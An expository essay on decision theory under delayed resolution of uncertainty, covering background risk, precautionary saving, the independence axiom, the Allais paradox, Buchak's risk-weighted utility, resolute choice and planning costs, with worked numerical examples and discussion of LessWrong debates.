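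From such examples, kilobug concluded that a general penalty on risky options that grows with the time until the result looks more like a way to fix the problem than like a bias. One commenter objected that the penalty should also depend on how likely the agent is to face a relevant decision during the wait. The calculation supports the objection. Not knowing the result of a lottery for a year does the ticket's owner no harm if she would have made all the same choices without the ticket. But even an hour's wait for a coin toss can lead to a large loss if she has to sign a lease before the result.

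### Why a pending gamble makes the next one look worse

An agent that has accepted bet 1 and is waiting for the coin owns 18 paperclips on average. If it owned 18 for certain, accepting bet 2 would raise its expected utility from 4.24 to 4.49. But it has an even chance of owning 9 or 27, so accepting bet 2 lowers its expected utility from 4.10 to 3.78. The agent therefore refuses a bet it would otherwise accept, because of a separate gamble that doesn't change the bet's odds or prize.

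Economists call the separate gamble a background risk. In *Risk Vulnerability and the Tempering Effect of Background Risk*, Gollier and Pratt (1996) call an agent risk vulnerable if adding an unfair background risk, which brings no gain on average, always makes it more averse to any other independent risk. Equivalently, an unfair background risk can never make an undesirable bet desirable to the agent. A risk-vulnerable agent also puts less money into risky assets when it has an unfair background risk.

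Not every concave utility curve has this property. Gollier and Pratt give a sufficient condition for agents whose absolute risk aversion A(w), the measure of the curve's bend, falls as their wealth rises. It is enough that

A''(w) ≥ A'(w)·A(w),

where A' is the slope of A and A'' is the rate at which that slope changes. For CRRA utility, A(w) is γ/w. The left-hand side is then 2γ/w³, which is positive, and the right-hand side is −γ²/w³, which is negative. The condition therefore holds for every risk-averse CRRA agent, including the one with paperclips.

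Background risk makes an agent more cautious even if the agent will never learn the result, so it is distinct from the value of information. Conversely, the diner would pay to see the coin, but the toss doesn't make her more cautious, because neither the spoon nor the knife is the safer choice.

The two effects often occur together when losses do more harm in combination than the sum of their separate harms. In kilobug's second story, a young hunter called Daneel eats an unfamiliar fruit to test whether it is safe for his tribe. Back at camp, he finds a rival proposing to the woman he hopes to marry, and he has to decide at once whether to challenge the rival to a fight. Daneel could recover from a beating or from a bad fruit, but he might not survive both. He would fight if he knew that the fruit was harmless, but he won't know until the next day. If he had eaten only familiar food, he could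 have made the decision without this worry.

### When independent bets do not interact

For some agents, an unresolved bet has no effect on the next one. Suppose an agent with wealth w has already accepted a gamble with payoff X and must now choose a second gamble, with payoff Y, from several that are all independent of X. If its utility is CARA, its expected utility is

E[−e^(−r(w + X + Y))/r] = −(1/r) · e^(−rw) · E[e^(−rX)] · E[e^(−rY)].

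Because X and Y are independent, the average of the product equals the product of the averages. The factors that contain w and X are positive and don't depend on which second gamble the agent chooses. The agent should therefore choose the gamble with the lowest E[e^(−rY)] whatever X turns out to be, so learning X first has no value.

For example, a CARA agent with r = 0.01 would accept both of kilobug's bets. It would accept bet 2 whether it had 9 paperclips, had 27, or didn't yet know which. With r = 0.1, it would refuse both bets, regardless of when the coin landed.

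With linear utility, expected utility is w + E[X] + E[Y], so the agent chooses whichever second gamble has the highest average payoff, and knowing X doesn't help. For utility curves that are neither linear nor CARA, the choice between some gambles depends on wealth, so for some pairs of independent bets, the agent benefits from learning the first result before choosing the second.

These results hold only if the payoffs are independent and add up. If both gambles depend on the same facts, knowing the result of the first can help an agent choose the second, even if its utility is linear. If the decision made during the wait is something other than a bet, the unresolved gamble can affect it even under CARA utility. For example, a CARA agent that must choose this year's spending before it learns next year's income would spend more if it knew that a large income was coming.

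### Spending before the result arrives

Economists studied the problem through decisions about spending long before the exchange on LessWrong. Mossin (1969) took it up in *A Note on Uncertainty and Preferences in a Temporal Context*. Spence and Zeckhauser (1972), in *The Effect of the Timing of Consumption Decisions*, examined how the choice between lotteries depends on the timing of these decisions and of a lottery's result. Bordley (1988), in *The Cost of Delayed Lottery Resolution*, summarises the earlier work as showing that if people must make consumption decisions while they wait for the result, the utility of a lottery does not equal the expected utility of its consequences.

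Suppose a worker has a sum of money to live on for two years, and her utility is the sum of the square roots of her spending in each year. If the sum of money is 50 for certain, she spends 25 each year. Now suppose the sum of money is equally likely to be 20 or 80. If she learns the amount before she spends anything, she spends either 10 or 40 a year, and the gamble is as good to her as a sure 45. If she learns it only at the end of the first year, she does best to spend about 14 in the first year, which leaves either 6 or 66 for the second. The gamble is then as good to her as a sure 40.8, so the delay raises her risk premium from 5 to about 9.2.

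Her low spending in the first year is an example of precautionary saving. Dreze and Modigliani (1972), in *Consumption decisions under uncertainty*, found that riskier future income reduces present consumption if the slope of the utility curve falls more and more slowly as consumption rises. The square root has this property. The worker saves more because she might have only 20. If she turns out to have 80, she will wish she had spent more in the first year.

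Bordley derived a formula for the utility of a delayed lottery when the stakes are relatively small, and found it consistent with many of the observations that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky had made about people's choices. A rough estimate of the cost of waiting takes only a few steps. Suppose the best action shifts by m for each extra unit of payoff. An agent that has to act first will choose roughly the action that suits the average payoff. If the payoff then differs from the average by d, its action will be off by m·d, which costs it about ½·h·(m·d)². The number h measures how steeply utility falls away on either side of the best action. Averaging over the possible payoffs gives

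cost of waiting ≈ ½ · h · m² · σ²,

where σ² is the variance of the payoff. For the worker, m is ½, because she would spend half of any extra money in the first year. The variance is 900 and h is 0.004, so the estimate is 0.45 units of utility. The true cost is 0.46.

Like the Arrow-Pratt risk premium, this cost quadruples when the stake doubles, so it is tiny for small bets. Adding a delay therefore doesn't save the explanation of Johnny's behaviour that Rabin's theorem undermines. Waiting a week to learn whether he has won $11 or lost $10 will barely affect how well he plans his spending. But the estimate assumes that he can adjust his actions smoothly. If a difference of $10 could decide whether he signs a lease, the delay might cost him much more.

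### Gambles that are worth taking because they resolve early

The same reasoning can favour a gamble over a safe option. For example, a farmer with linear utility can plant wheat, which earns 10 times its market price, or barley, which always earns 8. If the price of wheat is certain to be 1, he plants wheat and earns 10. If the price is equally likely to be 0 or 2 and he learns it only after planting, he still plants wheat and earns 10 on average. But if he learns the price before planting, he plants barley when it is 0 and wheat when it is 2, and earns 14 on average. He should then prefer the uncertain price to the certain one.

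This happens because he can choose his action to suit the result. His earnings from each crop form a straight line when plotted against the price. The most he can earn at each price follows the higher line, so it bends upwards, and by Jensen's inequality he does better on average with the gamble. If he has to plant before he learns the price, his earnings follow a single line and he is neutral between the gamble and its average. So a delay deprives this farmer of a benefit, but it doesn't make the uncertain price worse than the steady one. If he penalised all slow gambles, he would pay for a steady price that he doesn't need.

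A gamble that loses money on average can also be worth taking for the information it yields. Suppose a company owns two neighbouring plots, and there is a 40% chance that both contain oil and a 60% chance that neither does. Drilling a well costs 5, and a well that strikes oil brings in 10. A single well loses 1 on average, so a company that has to decide on both at once should drill neither. If it can see the result of the first well before deciding on the second, it should drill the first. There is a 40% chance that the first well strikes oil, in which case the company can drill the second for a certain profit of 5. That chance adds 2 on average to the first well's expected loss of 1, so the plan gains 1 on average.

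In 1979 the economist Martin Weitzman similarly concluded that someone searching through risky options one at a time should, other things being equal, first try those with more widely spread payoffs. A bad result does little harm, because the searcher can move on to another option, while a good one may end the search. This advice depends on learning each result before making the next choice, and the spread would no longer be an advantage if the searcher had to commit permanently to an option before learning what it was worth.

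### What people pay to find out sooner

People may want an early result because it helps them plan or because they dislike suspense. Chew and Epstein (1989), in *The Structure of Preferences and Attitudes Towards the Timing of the Resolution*, note that the timing of a result generally matters for preferences over income when those preferences come from preferences over consumption, which is the planning motive. Some economic models also assume that people like early news about consumption itself, even when it is too late to change anything.

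Meissner and Pfeiffer (2017), in *Measuring Preferences Over the Temporal Resolution of Consumption Uncertainty*, tried to measure this taste on its own. They recruited 61 people in Berlin, mostly students, for a first session and two later sessions of 90 minutes each. In the later sessions, participants split their time between watching YouTube and the tedious task of moving sliders on a screen. A coin toss determined whether they would work for 5 or 85 minutes in the last session. They could choose to toss the coin in the first session, five weeks ahead, or at the start of the last. Meissner and Pfeiffer varied how much work each choice would require in the middle session to find out how much viewing time people would give up for the earlier toss.

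On average, participants would give up 4.52% of their expected viewing time, or about four minutes. The median was zero. About 59% would give up less than 2%, while 15% would give up more than 10%, and nobody strongly preferred to find out late. These amounts are small compared with those in some economic models. In one influential model of asset prices, people would give up 31% of their lifetime consumption to resolve all uncertainty early.

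The experiment therefore suggests that most people care little about early news they can't use. It doesn't show how much they would give up for news they can use, because Meissner and Pfeiffer designed it to remove the planning motive as far as possible. They acknowledge that some participants may still have found it useful to know how long they would be watching YouTube, so the 4.52% may overstate the pure taste for early news. Experiments that pay people in money mix this taste with the planning motive, since someone who knows her future income can adjust her spending straight away.

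## Whether the cost of waiting contradicts the independence axiom

An agent that turns down a gamble because the wait would spoil its other plans can seem to violate the independence axiom, one of the four axioms behind expected utility. In the 2013 post *The VNM independence axiom ignores the value of information*, kilobug argued that such an agent does violate the axiom, and that the axiom is at fault. The post started the LessWrong debate in which Benelliott distinguished three meanings of risk aversion.

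### Two trips and a laptop

In kilobug's example, a traveller would most like a trip to Ecuador, then a new laptop, then a trip to Iceland. She can choose between two coin tosses. One yields Ecuador or the laptop, and the other yields Ecuador or Iceland. The argument then runs as follows:

1. She prefers the laptop to Iceland.
2. By independence, she must therefore prefer the toss for Ecuador or the laptop to the toss for Ecuador or Iceland.
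3. Before the coin lands, she has to decide whether to book days off, buy a backpack and apply for a passport. If both possible prizes are trips, she knows that this work will pay off.
4. She can therefore sensibly prefer the toss for Ecuador or Iceland.
5. So a sensible agent can violate independence.

Suppose her utilities are as follows.

| Prize | If she prepared for a trip | If she did not |
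|---|---|---|
| Ecuador | 10 | 4 |
| Laptop | 6 | 8 |
| Iceland | 7 | 1 |

If she knows which prize is coming, Ecuador is worth 10 to her, the laptop 8 and Iceland 7. If the coin will decide between Ecuador and the laptop, her best option is to prepare, which has an expected value of 8. If it will decide between Ecuador and Iceland, preparing is again her best option, with an expected value of 8.5. So she prefers the second toss, even though she likes the laptop more than Iceland.

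kilobug gave a second example with prices. A grandmother will toss a coin to decide which of two grandchildren gets a present. A trip around the world is worth $2,000 to one of them but requires $100 of paperwork in advance, and driving lessons are worth $1,850 and require none. If the present were certain, the trip would be better, by $1,900 to $1,850. With an even chance of getting it, the grandchild must pay for the paperwork anyway, so the trip is worth $900 and the lessons $925. The trip is better only if the chance of getting it is above two thirds. If the paperwork could wait until after the toss, the even chance of the trip would be worth $950, and the grandchild would prefer it again.

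### What counts as an outcome

Nisan, another commenter, replied that the outcomes in the axiom are whole histories, which include what the agent does while it waits. Benelliott made the same point by splitting each of kilobug's three prizes in two, according to whether the traveller has prepared. "A laptop" becomes two outcomes, worth 8 and 6 in the table. When she preferred the laptop to Iceland, she was comparing a laptop without wasted preparation to a trip she had prepared for. She prepares in both coin tosses, so the relevant comparison is between Iceland at 7 and a laptop with wasted preparation at 6. She prefers Iceland, so independence requires her to prefer the toss for Ecuador or Iceland, which she does.

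kilobug objected that this rescues the axiom by changing the choices, and that a truly full description would leave it with nothing to do. A standard illustration of independence is that someone who prefers an apple to an orange should also prefer a 55% chance of an apple, and otherwise cholera, to a 55% chance of an orange, and otherwise cholera. But if outcomes are whole histories, the prize in the first gamble is "an apple after nearly catching cholera", which is a different outcome from "an apple". No two choices would ever share an outcome, because the agent would remember which options it had.

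Benelliott accepted that no two histories are exactly alike, but compared this to geometry, which is useful even though no desk has a perfectly straight edge. An agent can treat two outcomes as the same if the difference between them is too small to matter. As a rule of thumb, Benelliott suggested ignoring prizes the agent might have won but didn't, and including any decisions it makes during a long wait.

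Benelliott's rule is a good answer to kilobug's objection. It includes the prize and the preparation in the description of an outcome but leaves out most memories, so the axiom still rules out some preferences. For example, if the traveller has already packed and paid for everything, she violates independence by preferring Iceland to the laptop but a toss for Ecuador or the laptop to a toss for Ecuador or Iceland. Wasted preparation can't explain these preferences, because she has prepared in every case. The objection succeeds only if the description of an outcome includes everything.

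A more practical complaint was that the number of outcomes quickly becomes unmanageable. Ten yes-or-no preparations would split every prize into 1,024 outcomes. The commenter gwern replied that this is a reason to approximate, as with any problem too hard to solve exactly, and doesn't make the axioms false.

### Induced preferences

Economists had settled the formal point decades earlier. In the notation used for the value of information, an agent that must act before it learns the prize values a gamble F at

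V(F) = max over a of E_F[u(x, a)],

where E_F is the average over the prizes in F. If the agent ranks gambles by V, economists call the resulting preferences *induced*, because they result from the decisions that the agent must make before the outcomes are known.

Now mix two gambles, so that the agent faces F with probability p and G otherwise. It must choose one action for the whole mixture, so

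V(pF + (1 − p)G) = max over a of {p·E_F[u(x, a)] + (1 − p)·E_G[u(x, a)]} ≤ p·V(F) + (1 − p)·V(G).

The right-hand side can't be smaller, because there the agent can choose a different action for each gamble. V is therefore convex in the probabilities (it bends upwards), like Ramsey's curve. The two sides would always be equal if the agent maximised the expected utility of the prizes alone, but here they are equal only if some action is best for both F and G.

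For the traveller, preparing is best for both Ecuador and Iceland, so a toss between them is worth 8.5, the average of 10 and 7. The best actions for Ecuador and the laptop differ, so a toss between them is worth only 8, although their average is 9. The difference of 1 is the value of knowing the result before she prepares. Replacing Iceland with the laptop improves one prize by 1, which would raise the value of the toss by 0.5 because she gets that prize half the time. But she also loses 1 by not knowing the result in time, so the toss ends up worth 0.5 less.

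In the LessWrong debate, kilobug was therefore right that the traveller's preferences between gambles over prizes violate independence, and Nisan and Benelliott were right that her preferences between gambles over combinations of prizes and preparations satisfy it.

Convexity also means that the need to plan can make a mixture worse than both of its ingredients, as with the diner's toss between soup and steak, but never better than both. A parent with one car to give away might prefer tossing a coin between two children to giving the car to either one outright. The need to plan can't explain that preference, although a concern for fairness might.

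### A taste for early results

*Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty and Dynamic Choice Theory* (Kreps and Porteus, 1978) gives axioms for an agent that cares when it learns the outcome of a gamble, and shows that no single utility function over payoffs can represent its choices.

In a simple version of their model with two dates, the agent calculates the expected utility v of whatever remains uncertain until the later date, applies an increasing function φ to v, and averages φ(v) over what it might learn at the earlier date. Suppose φ(v) = v² and the agent has an even chance of a prize with utility 6 or one with utility 10. If it learns the prize early, the gamble is worth (36 + 100)/2 = 68. If it learns the prize late, the gamble is worth 8² = 64. It therefore prefers to learn early, even if it has nothing to decide in between. If φ were concave, it would prefer to learn late.

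An agent like this still satisfies independence among gambles that resolve on the same date, because φ preserves their order. If it prefers a laptop to Iceland, it must also prefer a late coin toss between Ecuador and the laptop to a late coin toss between Ecuador and Iceland. So the model can represent a preference for learning the outcome early, but if it describes only the prizes, it can't represent kilobug's traveller.

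The next question was where such a wish might come from. Kreps and Porteus offered an explanation in 1979 based on decisions the agent makes in the meantime, and Machina (1984), in *Temporal risk and the nature of induced preferences*, examined a slightly more general class of preferences. Ergin and Sarver (2015), in *Hidden actions and preferences for timing of resolution of uncertainty*, extended the explanation much further. They proved that any preference for early results that satisfies their axioms looks exactly like the behaviour of an agent that takes a hidden action between the early news and the late news. If the agent has no further choice among prizes, a simple case of their formula is

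V = E_early[max over θ of {E_late[U(x, θ)] − c(θ)}],

where θ is the hidden action and c(θ) its cost. Early news helps because the agent can choose θ to suit it.

One of their examples concerns a student who doesn't yet know which of two equally likely schools she will attend, and whose family must buy a house near one of them. Suppose the better school is worth 10 with a nearby house and 8 with a distant one, and the worse school is worth 6 with a nearby house and 3 with a distant one. If the family learns which school it is before buying, its expected utility is 8. If it must buy before it knows, it does best to buy near the worse school, and its expected utility is 7. An economist who didn't know about the house would see a family willing to give up 1 unit of utility for early news, apparently for its own sake.

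The working paper *Hidden Actions and Preferences for Timing of Resolution of Uncertainty* (Ergin and Sarver, 2012) also covers agents that prefer to learn results late. Such an agent behaves as if a malevolent nature chose the hidden action, so it prefers nature to choose before the news arrives.

None of this proves that a hidden action exists whenever someone wants early news. Ergin and Sarver showed that the choices are the same whether or not the action exists, and they allow it to be psychological, such as preparing oneself for disappointment. Kubler, Selden and Wei (2026) still distinguish a "pure psychic" preference about timing from the planning motive. Meissner and Pfeiffer tried to remove the planning motive from their experiment.

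### The Allais paradox

kilobug also used the value of information to defend a common pattern of choices that economists have known about since 1953. In the Allais paradox, people first choose between €1 million for certain and a gamble with an 89% chance of €1 million, a 10% chance of €5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Most take the certain million. They then choose between an 11% chance of €1 million and a 10% chance of €5 million, with nothing otherwise. Most now try for the €5 million.

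No utility function over the amounts of money allows both choices. Writing u(1) for the utility of €1 million, and so on, the first choice requires

u(1) > 0.89·u(1) + 0.10·u(5) + 0.01·u(0),

which simplifies to 0.11·u(1) > 0.10·u(5) + 0.01·u(0). The second choice requires the opposite inequality. The two pairs of options differ only in an 89% chance that both options in a pair share: it yields €1 million in the first pair and nothing in the second. By independence, this shared part shouldn't matter.

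Planning can produce these choices if a person has to commit before the money arrives. Suppose a woman must decide today whether to sign a contract for a house but won't learn her prize until next month.

| Prize | Utility if she signed | Utility if she did not |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −20 | 0 |
| €1 million | 12 | 10 |
| €5 million | 14 | 12 |

If she takes the certain million, she signs and gets a utility of 12. If she takes the gamble, signing is still her best option, but the 1% chance of owing money she doesn't have reduces her expected utility to 11.88, so she takes the certain million. In the second pair, her chance of winning is too small to risk signing. Without signing, the 10% chance of €5 million is worth 1.2 and the 11% chance of €1 million is worth 1.1, so she tries for the €5 million. She makes the usual Allais choices while maximising expected utility.

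If she learns her prize before she has to sign, the pattern disappears. The certain million is still worth 12, but the gamble is now worth 0.89 × 12 + 0.10 × 14 = 12.08, because she will sign only if she wins. She takes the gamble in the first pair and tries for the €5 million in the second, as independence requires.

A commenter raised this problem in a reply to kilobug, noting that the certainty probably lasts a few seconds, with nothing else to decide in that time. kilobug answered that the question is usually worded without specifying when the prize arrives, so people may reasonably allow for a delay. A possible delay might explain some answers to a vague question, but it can't justify the same choices when payment is immediate.

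kilobug then added that someone who turns down certain money and loses may regret it, or look foolish to others. The philosopher Elliott Thornley made a similar point in reply to *On The Independence Axiom*, a 2026 LessWrong essay that rejects the axiom. Getting nothing after giving up a certain million may be more disappointing than getting nothing when that was likely all along. These are then different outcomes, and the choices don't violate independence. Another commenter suggested a test in which the chooser never learns the result, for example because the money goes to a charity. Thornley knew of no such study.

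The essayist thinks the appeal to disappointment is too easy, because it could be used to excuse any pattern of choices, and instead defends the Allais choices as a sensible response to the gamble as a whole. On this view, an agent with a large safety net can reasonably take more risk. A commenter pointed out that the Allais choices go the other way, since people play safe when the shared 89% chance pays a million and take the risk when it pays nothing.

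### Risk aversion in utility itself

Buchak's theory allows the Allais choices without any delay or disappointment. Her agent ranks a gamble's outcomes from worst to best. It starts with the utility of the worst and adds each improvement, multiplied by a weight that depends on the probability of doing at least that well. With two outcomes, the risk-weighted utility of a gamble is

u(worst) + r(p)·[u(best) − u(worst)],

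where p is the probability of the better outcome. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², the agent gives less weight to improvements it might not get. An even chance of utility 0 or 10 is then worth 0.25 × 10 = 2.5, so the agent would take a sure 3 over a gamble with an expected utility of 5. This is risk aversion in utility, and faster payment or more computing power wouldn't change it.

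Suppose winning nothing has utility 0, €1 million has utility 10 and €5 million has utility 15. With r(p) = p², the first Allais gamble is worth 0.99² × 10 + 0.10² × 5 = 9.85, so the agent takes the certain million. In the second pair, the chance of €1 million is worth 0.121 and the chance of €5 million is worth 0.15, so the agent chooses the chance of €5 million. With the same utilities, an ordinary expected utility maximiser would take the gamble in the first pair, since the gamble's expected utility is 10.4 and the certain million's is 10.

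An agent's attitude to information can distinguish this kind of caution from caution due to planning. The traveller, whose caution comes from planning, would pay to learn the result of the toss before preparing. But Peter Wakker in 1988 and Buchak in 2010 showed that agents who violate independence in this way can refuse free information. Good's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it covers only expected utility maximisers.

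For example, suppose Buchak's agent can have a sure utility of 8 or a bet that yields 10 or 0 with equal probability. Before it chooses, it can take a free test that predicts the result of the bet with 90% accuracy. Without the test, it takes the 8. After a favourable test, the bet would be worth 0.9² × 10 = 8.1, so it would bet. If it takes the test, it therefore has a 45% chance of getting 10, a 50% chance of 8 and a 5% chance of 0. Before the test, this prospect is worth

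0.95² × 8 + 0.45² × 2 = 7.625.

That is less than 8, so the agent would rather not know. An expected utility maximiser would take the test and raise its expected utility from 8 to 8.5.

Grant, Kajii and Polak (2000), in *Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty and Recursive Non‐expected Utility Models*, found a similar conflict in rank-dependent theories, the family to which Buchak's belongs. They studied agents that evaluate a gamble in stages, starting from the last. If such an agent never prefers to learn a result later rather than earlier, its preferences must almost reduce to the kind that Kreps and Porteus described, which obey independence at each date and so allow little of Buchak's kind of caution.

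Her agent avoids the test only because it expects to act on a favourable result. If it could see the result and still take the 8, the test would not harm it. So whether its caution is rational depends partly on whether it should follow a plan it will later want to abandon.

### Hammond's argument and resolute choice

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms don't settle whether the cost of waiting contradicts independence. Etchart (2002) quotes Machina's observation that they concern situations in which "all decisions are irrevocably made before the resolution of any uncertainty". *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility* (Hammond, 1988) instead starts with decision trees, in which an agent may choose both before and after chance events, and derives independence from how the agent should behave in them.

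An AI model wrote a summary of the premises, Hammond endorsed it, and Grilo (2026) posted it in *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*. One premise is that only consequences matter, so if two decision trees make the same consequences available, the agent should end up with the same ones in both. Another is that at each point the agent should choose as it would if the rest of the tree were a new problem. These requirements must hold for every finite tree. Together they imply independence, and if choices also vary continuously with the probabilities, the agent must maximise expected utility.

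Buchak's agent can't meet both requirements in the Allais case. Suppose it has an 89% chance of receiving €1 million, and otherwise must choose between €1 million and a 10-in-11 chance of €5 million. This setup offers the same final probabilities as the first Allais pair, in which the agent chose the certain million. But if it reaches the later choice and treats it as new, it values the million at 10 and the gamble at (10/11)² × 15 = 12.4. It therefore takes the gamble, abandoning the plan it preferred at the start.

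A trader could exploit this. Before the draw, an agent that is due to take the gamble would pay the trader a little to switch to the certain million. If the 11% case arises, it would pay again to switch back, leaving it with the gamble it started with and less money.

An agent could avoid this by predicting its later choice and planning around it, which decision theorists call sophisticated choice. But it would then give up as much as about 0.15 units of utility at the start to have the later choice taken away, the difference between the certain million at 10 and the gamble at 9.85. It could have had the same result without giving up any utility by sticking to its plan. The 2026 essay at first described sophisticated choosers as safe from exploitation, and the essayist added a correction after Thornley objected.

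In 1990, the philosopher Edward McClennen proposed a better defence, which he called resolute choice. A resolute agent picks the best plan at the start and carries it out, even if it would choose differently when treating a later decision as new. It would take the million in the 11% case, so the trader couldn't sell it the second switch. It could also take the free test and ignore the result. A resolute agent rejects Hammond's requirement to treat each later choice as a new problem, so, as the essayist stresses, Hammond's argument doesn't show that every agent that violates independence can be exploited.

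Thornley replied with a dilemma from the philosopher Johan Gustafsson. When the 11% case arises, either the agent still prefers the gamble and keeps the million against its own preference, or it has come to prefer the million, which leaves its original preferences undefended. The decision theorist Scott Garrabrant had suggested a possible way out in 2022. He said the usual argument for expected utility assumes that after observing something, you stop caring about possible worlds where you would have observed something else. If Buchak's agent still counted the 89% chance that didn't happen, it would compare 10 with 9.85 and willingly keep the million. But it would be giving weight to an outcome it knows can no longer occur.

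The essayist's own example is an agent that maximises the long-run growth rate of its wealth, and so never changes its aim partway through. Commenters replied that the example doesn't show a violation of independence. When bets multiply wealth, such an agent bets like one with logarithmic utility, which satisfies the axiom and also sticks to its plans. The essayist answered that the two differ when gains add up instead of multiplying, because the growth maximiser is then risk-neutral. One commenter objected that an agent that is risk-neutral about a bet that could lose half its wealth might be ruined, which would defeat its aim. The example therefore gives little reason to abandon independence, even if a resolute agent could do so without losing money to traders.

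kilobug's traveller doesn't need to be resolute. Suppose she has prepared for a trip, the coin rules out Ecuador, and someone then lets her choose between the laptop and Iceland. She chooses Iceland, by 7 to 6, exactly as she planned. A trader who offered her the laptop at that point couldn't charge her anything for it.

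## The cost of planning for several outcomes

The traveller had only one coin toss to plan around. If she were also waiting to hear about a job and a flat, she would face eight combinations of results, and the best use of her savings in the meantime might differ for each. An agent waiting for k gambles with two outcomes each may need up to 2^k plans. kilobug, who admitted to being slightly risk-averse, attributed this mainly to the extra planning. Unlike the loss of information, this burden would disappear if thinking took no time or effort.

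### A price for each plan

Suppose that each plan costs an agent c units of utility in time and effort, and that the agent already has k unresolved gambles. One more gamble doubles the number of plans from 2^k to 2^(k+1). The agent should accept it only if it beats the safe alternative by more than the cost of the extra plans, which is

c·2^(k+1) − c·2^k = c·2^k.

If c is 0.01, the advantage that the next gamble must offer grows as follows.

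| Gambles already unresolved | Plans needed with one more | Advantage needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 16 | 0.08 |
| 6 | 128 | 0.64 |
| 7 | 256 | 1.28 |
| 10 | 2,048 | 10.24 |

If every gamble on offer beats the safe alternative by 1 unit, the agent should accept seven and refuse an eighth until one of the seven resolves. A processor a thousand times as fast would let it hold 17 at once. So limited computation can make an agent turn down good gambles even if its utility is linear.

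But 2^k is an upper limit on the number of plans. Ten coin tosses for £10 each have 1,024 possible sequences of results but only 11 possible totals, and usually only the total matters. If ten gambles each affect a different decision, the agent can make two small plans for each, or 20 altogether. And if a result arrives before any decision that depends on it, the agent can wait and make only the plan it needs.

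The agent can also ignore a gamble until it resolves. Suppose this loses 0.5 units on average, because some decisions turn out badly. Then the agent never needs to require that a gamble beat the safe alternative by more than 0.5, however many gambles are unresolved. In the example, it should accept every gamble that beats the safe alternative by 1. Limited computation therefore justifies strong caution only if the gambles interact, the decisions can't wait, and bad decisions cause large losses.

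### A penalty on risk

Working out which gambles are worth planning for also takes thought, and a general penalty on risk would save some of it. Viliam_Bur, a commenter on kilobug's article, suggested that risk aversion may be a rough correction of this kind. Each gamble makes the others harder to evaluate, so a gamble probably looks better in isolation than it is.

The trouble is that planning costs don't depend on how widely the payoffs vary. They depend on how many decisions the agent has to make before the result arrives, and on whether the result matters to those decisions. For example, suppose an employee with linear utility can choose one of three rewards:

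- a sure 9;
- a bonus that is equally likely to be 0 or 20, which goes into a pension she can't touch for decades;
- a posting worth 9 or 10, depending on which of two cities her firm picks at the end of the year.

She will also learn the size of the bonus at the end of the year, but none of her decisions before then depend on it. The posting affects her lease, her child's school and her partner's job, and needs six extra plans at 0.5 each. Suppose she leaves planning out of the calculation and instead subtracts 2% of each reward's variance.

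| Reward | Average | Variance | Planning cost | Value after planning cost | Value after risk penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Pension bonus | 10 | 100 | 0 | 10 | 8 |
| Posting | 9.5 | 0.25 | 3 | 6.5 | 9.495 |

The penalty reverses the correct order and leads her to choose the posting, the worst of the three. Making the penalty grow with the length of the wait doesn't help, because both results arrive at the same time. Subtracting a fixed 3 from every gamble would be right for the posting but would make her refuse the pension bonus. A penalty works acceptably only for an agent whose gambles mostly need similar amounts of planning.

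### Whether thinking belongs in the utility function

Vaniver's alternative was to subtract the resources used for thinking from the value of each gamble. If a gamble yields 0 or 100 calories, and the agent burns 50 calories revising its plans, the net outcome is −50 or 50 calories.

kilobug had two objections. One was that a utility function should contain only what the agent values for its own sake, and a paperclip maximiser doesn't value quick thinking for its own sake. The other was that if utility depends on how well the agent will be able to maximise utility, the definition refers to itself. kilobug called this a "strange loop" and saw no reason why the calculation should ever end.

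Vaniver had a good answer to the first objection. The cost of planning belongs in the description of the outcome, like the sleepless night after a coin toss, so the utility function can stay the same. If the agent spends an hour planning when it could have made 40 paperclips, the outcome contains 40 fewer paperclips.

The second objection is more serious, because an agent that plans for tomorrow must consider how it will then plan for the day after, and so on. If it has a limited number of decisions to make, it can start from the last one, where there is no later planning to consider. For each situation it might face there, it takes the value of the best choice and subtracts the cost of finding that choice. This gives it numbers it can use to solve the previous decision. In kilobug's double bet, it would solve bet 2 before bet 1.

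An agent with no last decision can use discounting. Suppose it gains 1 unit a day forever and values a gain tomorrow at 90% of the same gain today. The total value V satisfies V = 1 + 0.9V, so V is 10. The agent could also find this by starting from a guess of 0 and repeatedly replacing V with 1 + 0.9V, which gives 1, 1.9, 2.71 and so on. Each round removes a tenth of the remaining error, so 44 rounds bring the answer to within 1% of 10.

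The method also works if the agent chooses actions and faces chance events, as long as its daily gains and losses are bounded. If two guesses about tomorrow's value differ by at most d in every situation, the values calculated from them for any action today differ by at most 0.9d, and so do the values of the best actions. Repeating the calculation therefore makes all guesses converge to the same answer. If planning lowers the daily gain by 0.2, V is 8 instead of 10, but the calculation still converges.

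Deciding how much to think also has a cost. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) considers an agent that subtracts from each plan's utility the cost of evaluating the plan. Finding the plan with the highest net utility is another maximisation problem, usually a harder one, and solving it has its own costs. These levels continue without end, so the agent can't start at the last one and work backwards. The paper concludes that an agent can't fully account for the cost of its own deliberation, though it can use rough estimates. It instead models an agent that keeps improving its plan until it is interrupted at a time it can't predict.

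The textbook chapter *Bounded Rationality* points out that expected utility theory specifies which act to choose but not how to find it. Suppose you can turn left, turn right, or sit down and calculate which is better. If calculating has any downside, such as lost time, then taking the turn it would recommend without calculating has a higher expected utility. You may not know which turn that is, but you can often choose it by habit or a rule of thumb. In an example the chapter takes from the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, you can catch a ball by moving so that your angle to it stays within a certain range, without calculating its path. You can stop deciding how to decide wherever a rule that takes little effort is good enough.

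### What stays hard

Working backwards guarantees an answer but may take far too long. If the world can be in any of 100 states at each of ten steps, there are 100^10 possible histories. The task is manageable if the agent always sees the current state and if what happens next depends only on that state and the agent's action. The agent then solves one small problem for each state at each step, or 1,000 in total.

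In 1987, Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis showed that planning becomes much harder when the agent can't see the state directly. The best action may then depend on everything the agent has observed so far. Even with a limited number of steps, the problem is as hard as any that a computer can solve with memory that grows only moderately with the problem's size. Nobody knows an efficient method for solving it.

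A coin that has landed out of sight is a hidden state, so unresolved gambles can make planning harder in this way. But the result concerns the worst cases, and planning around one coin toss is easy when the agent knows when it will learn the outcome.

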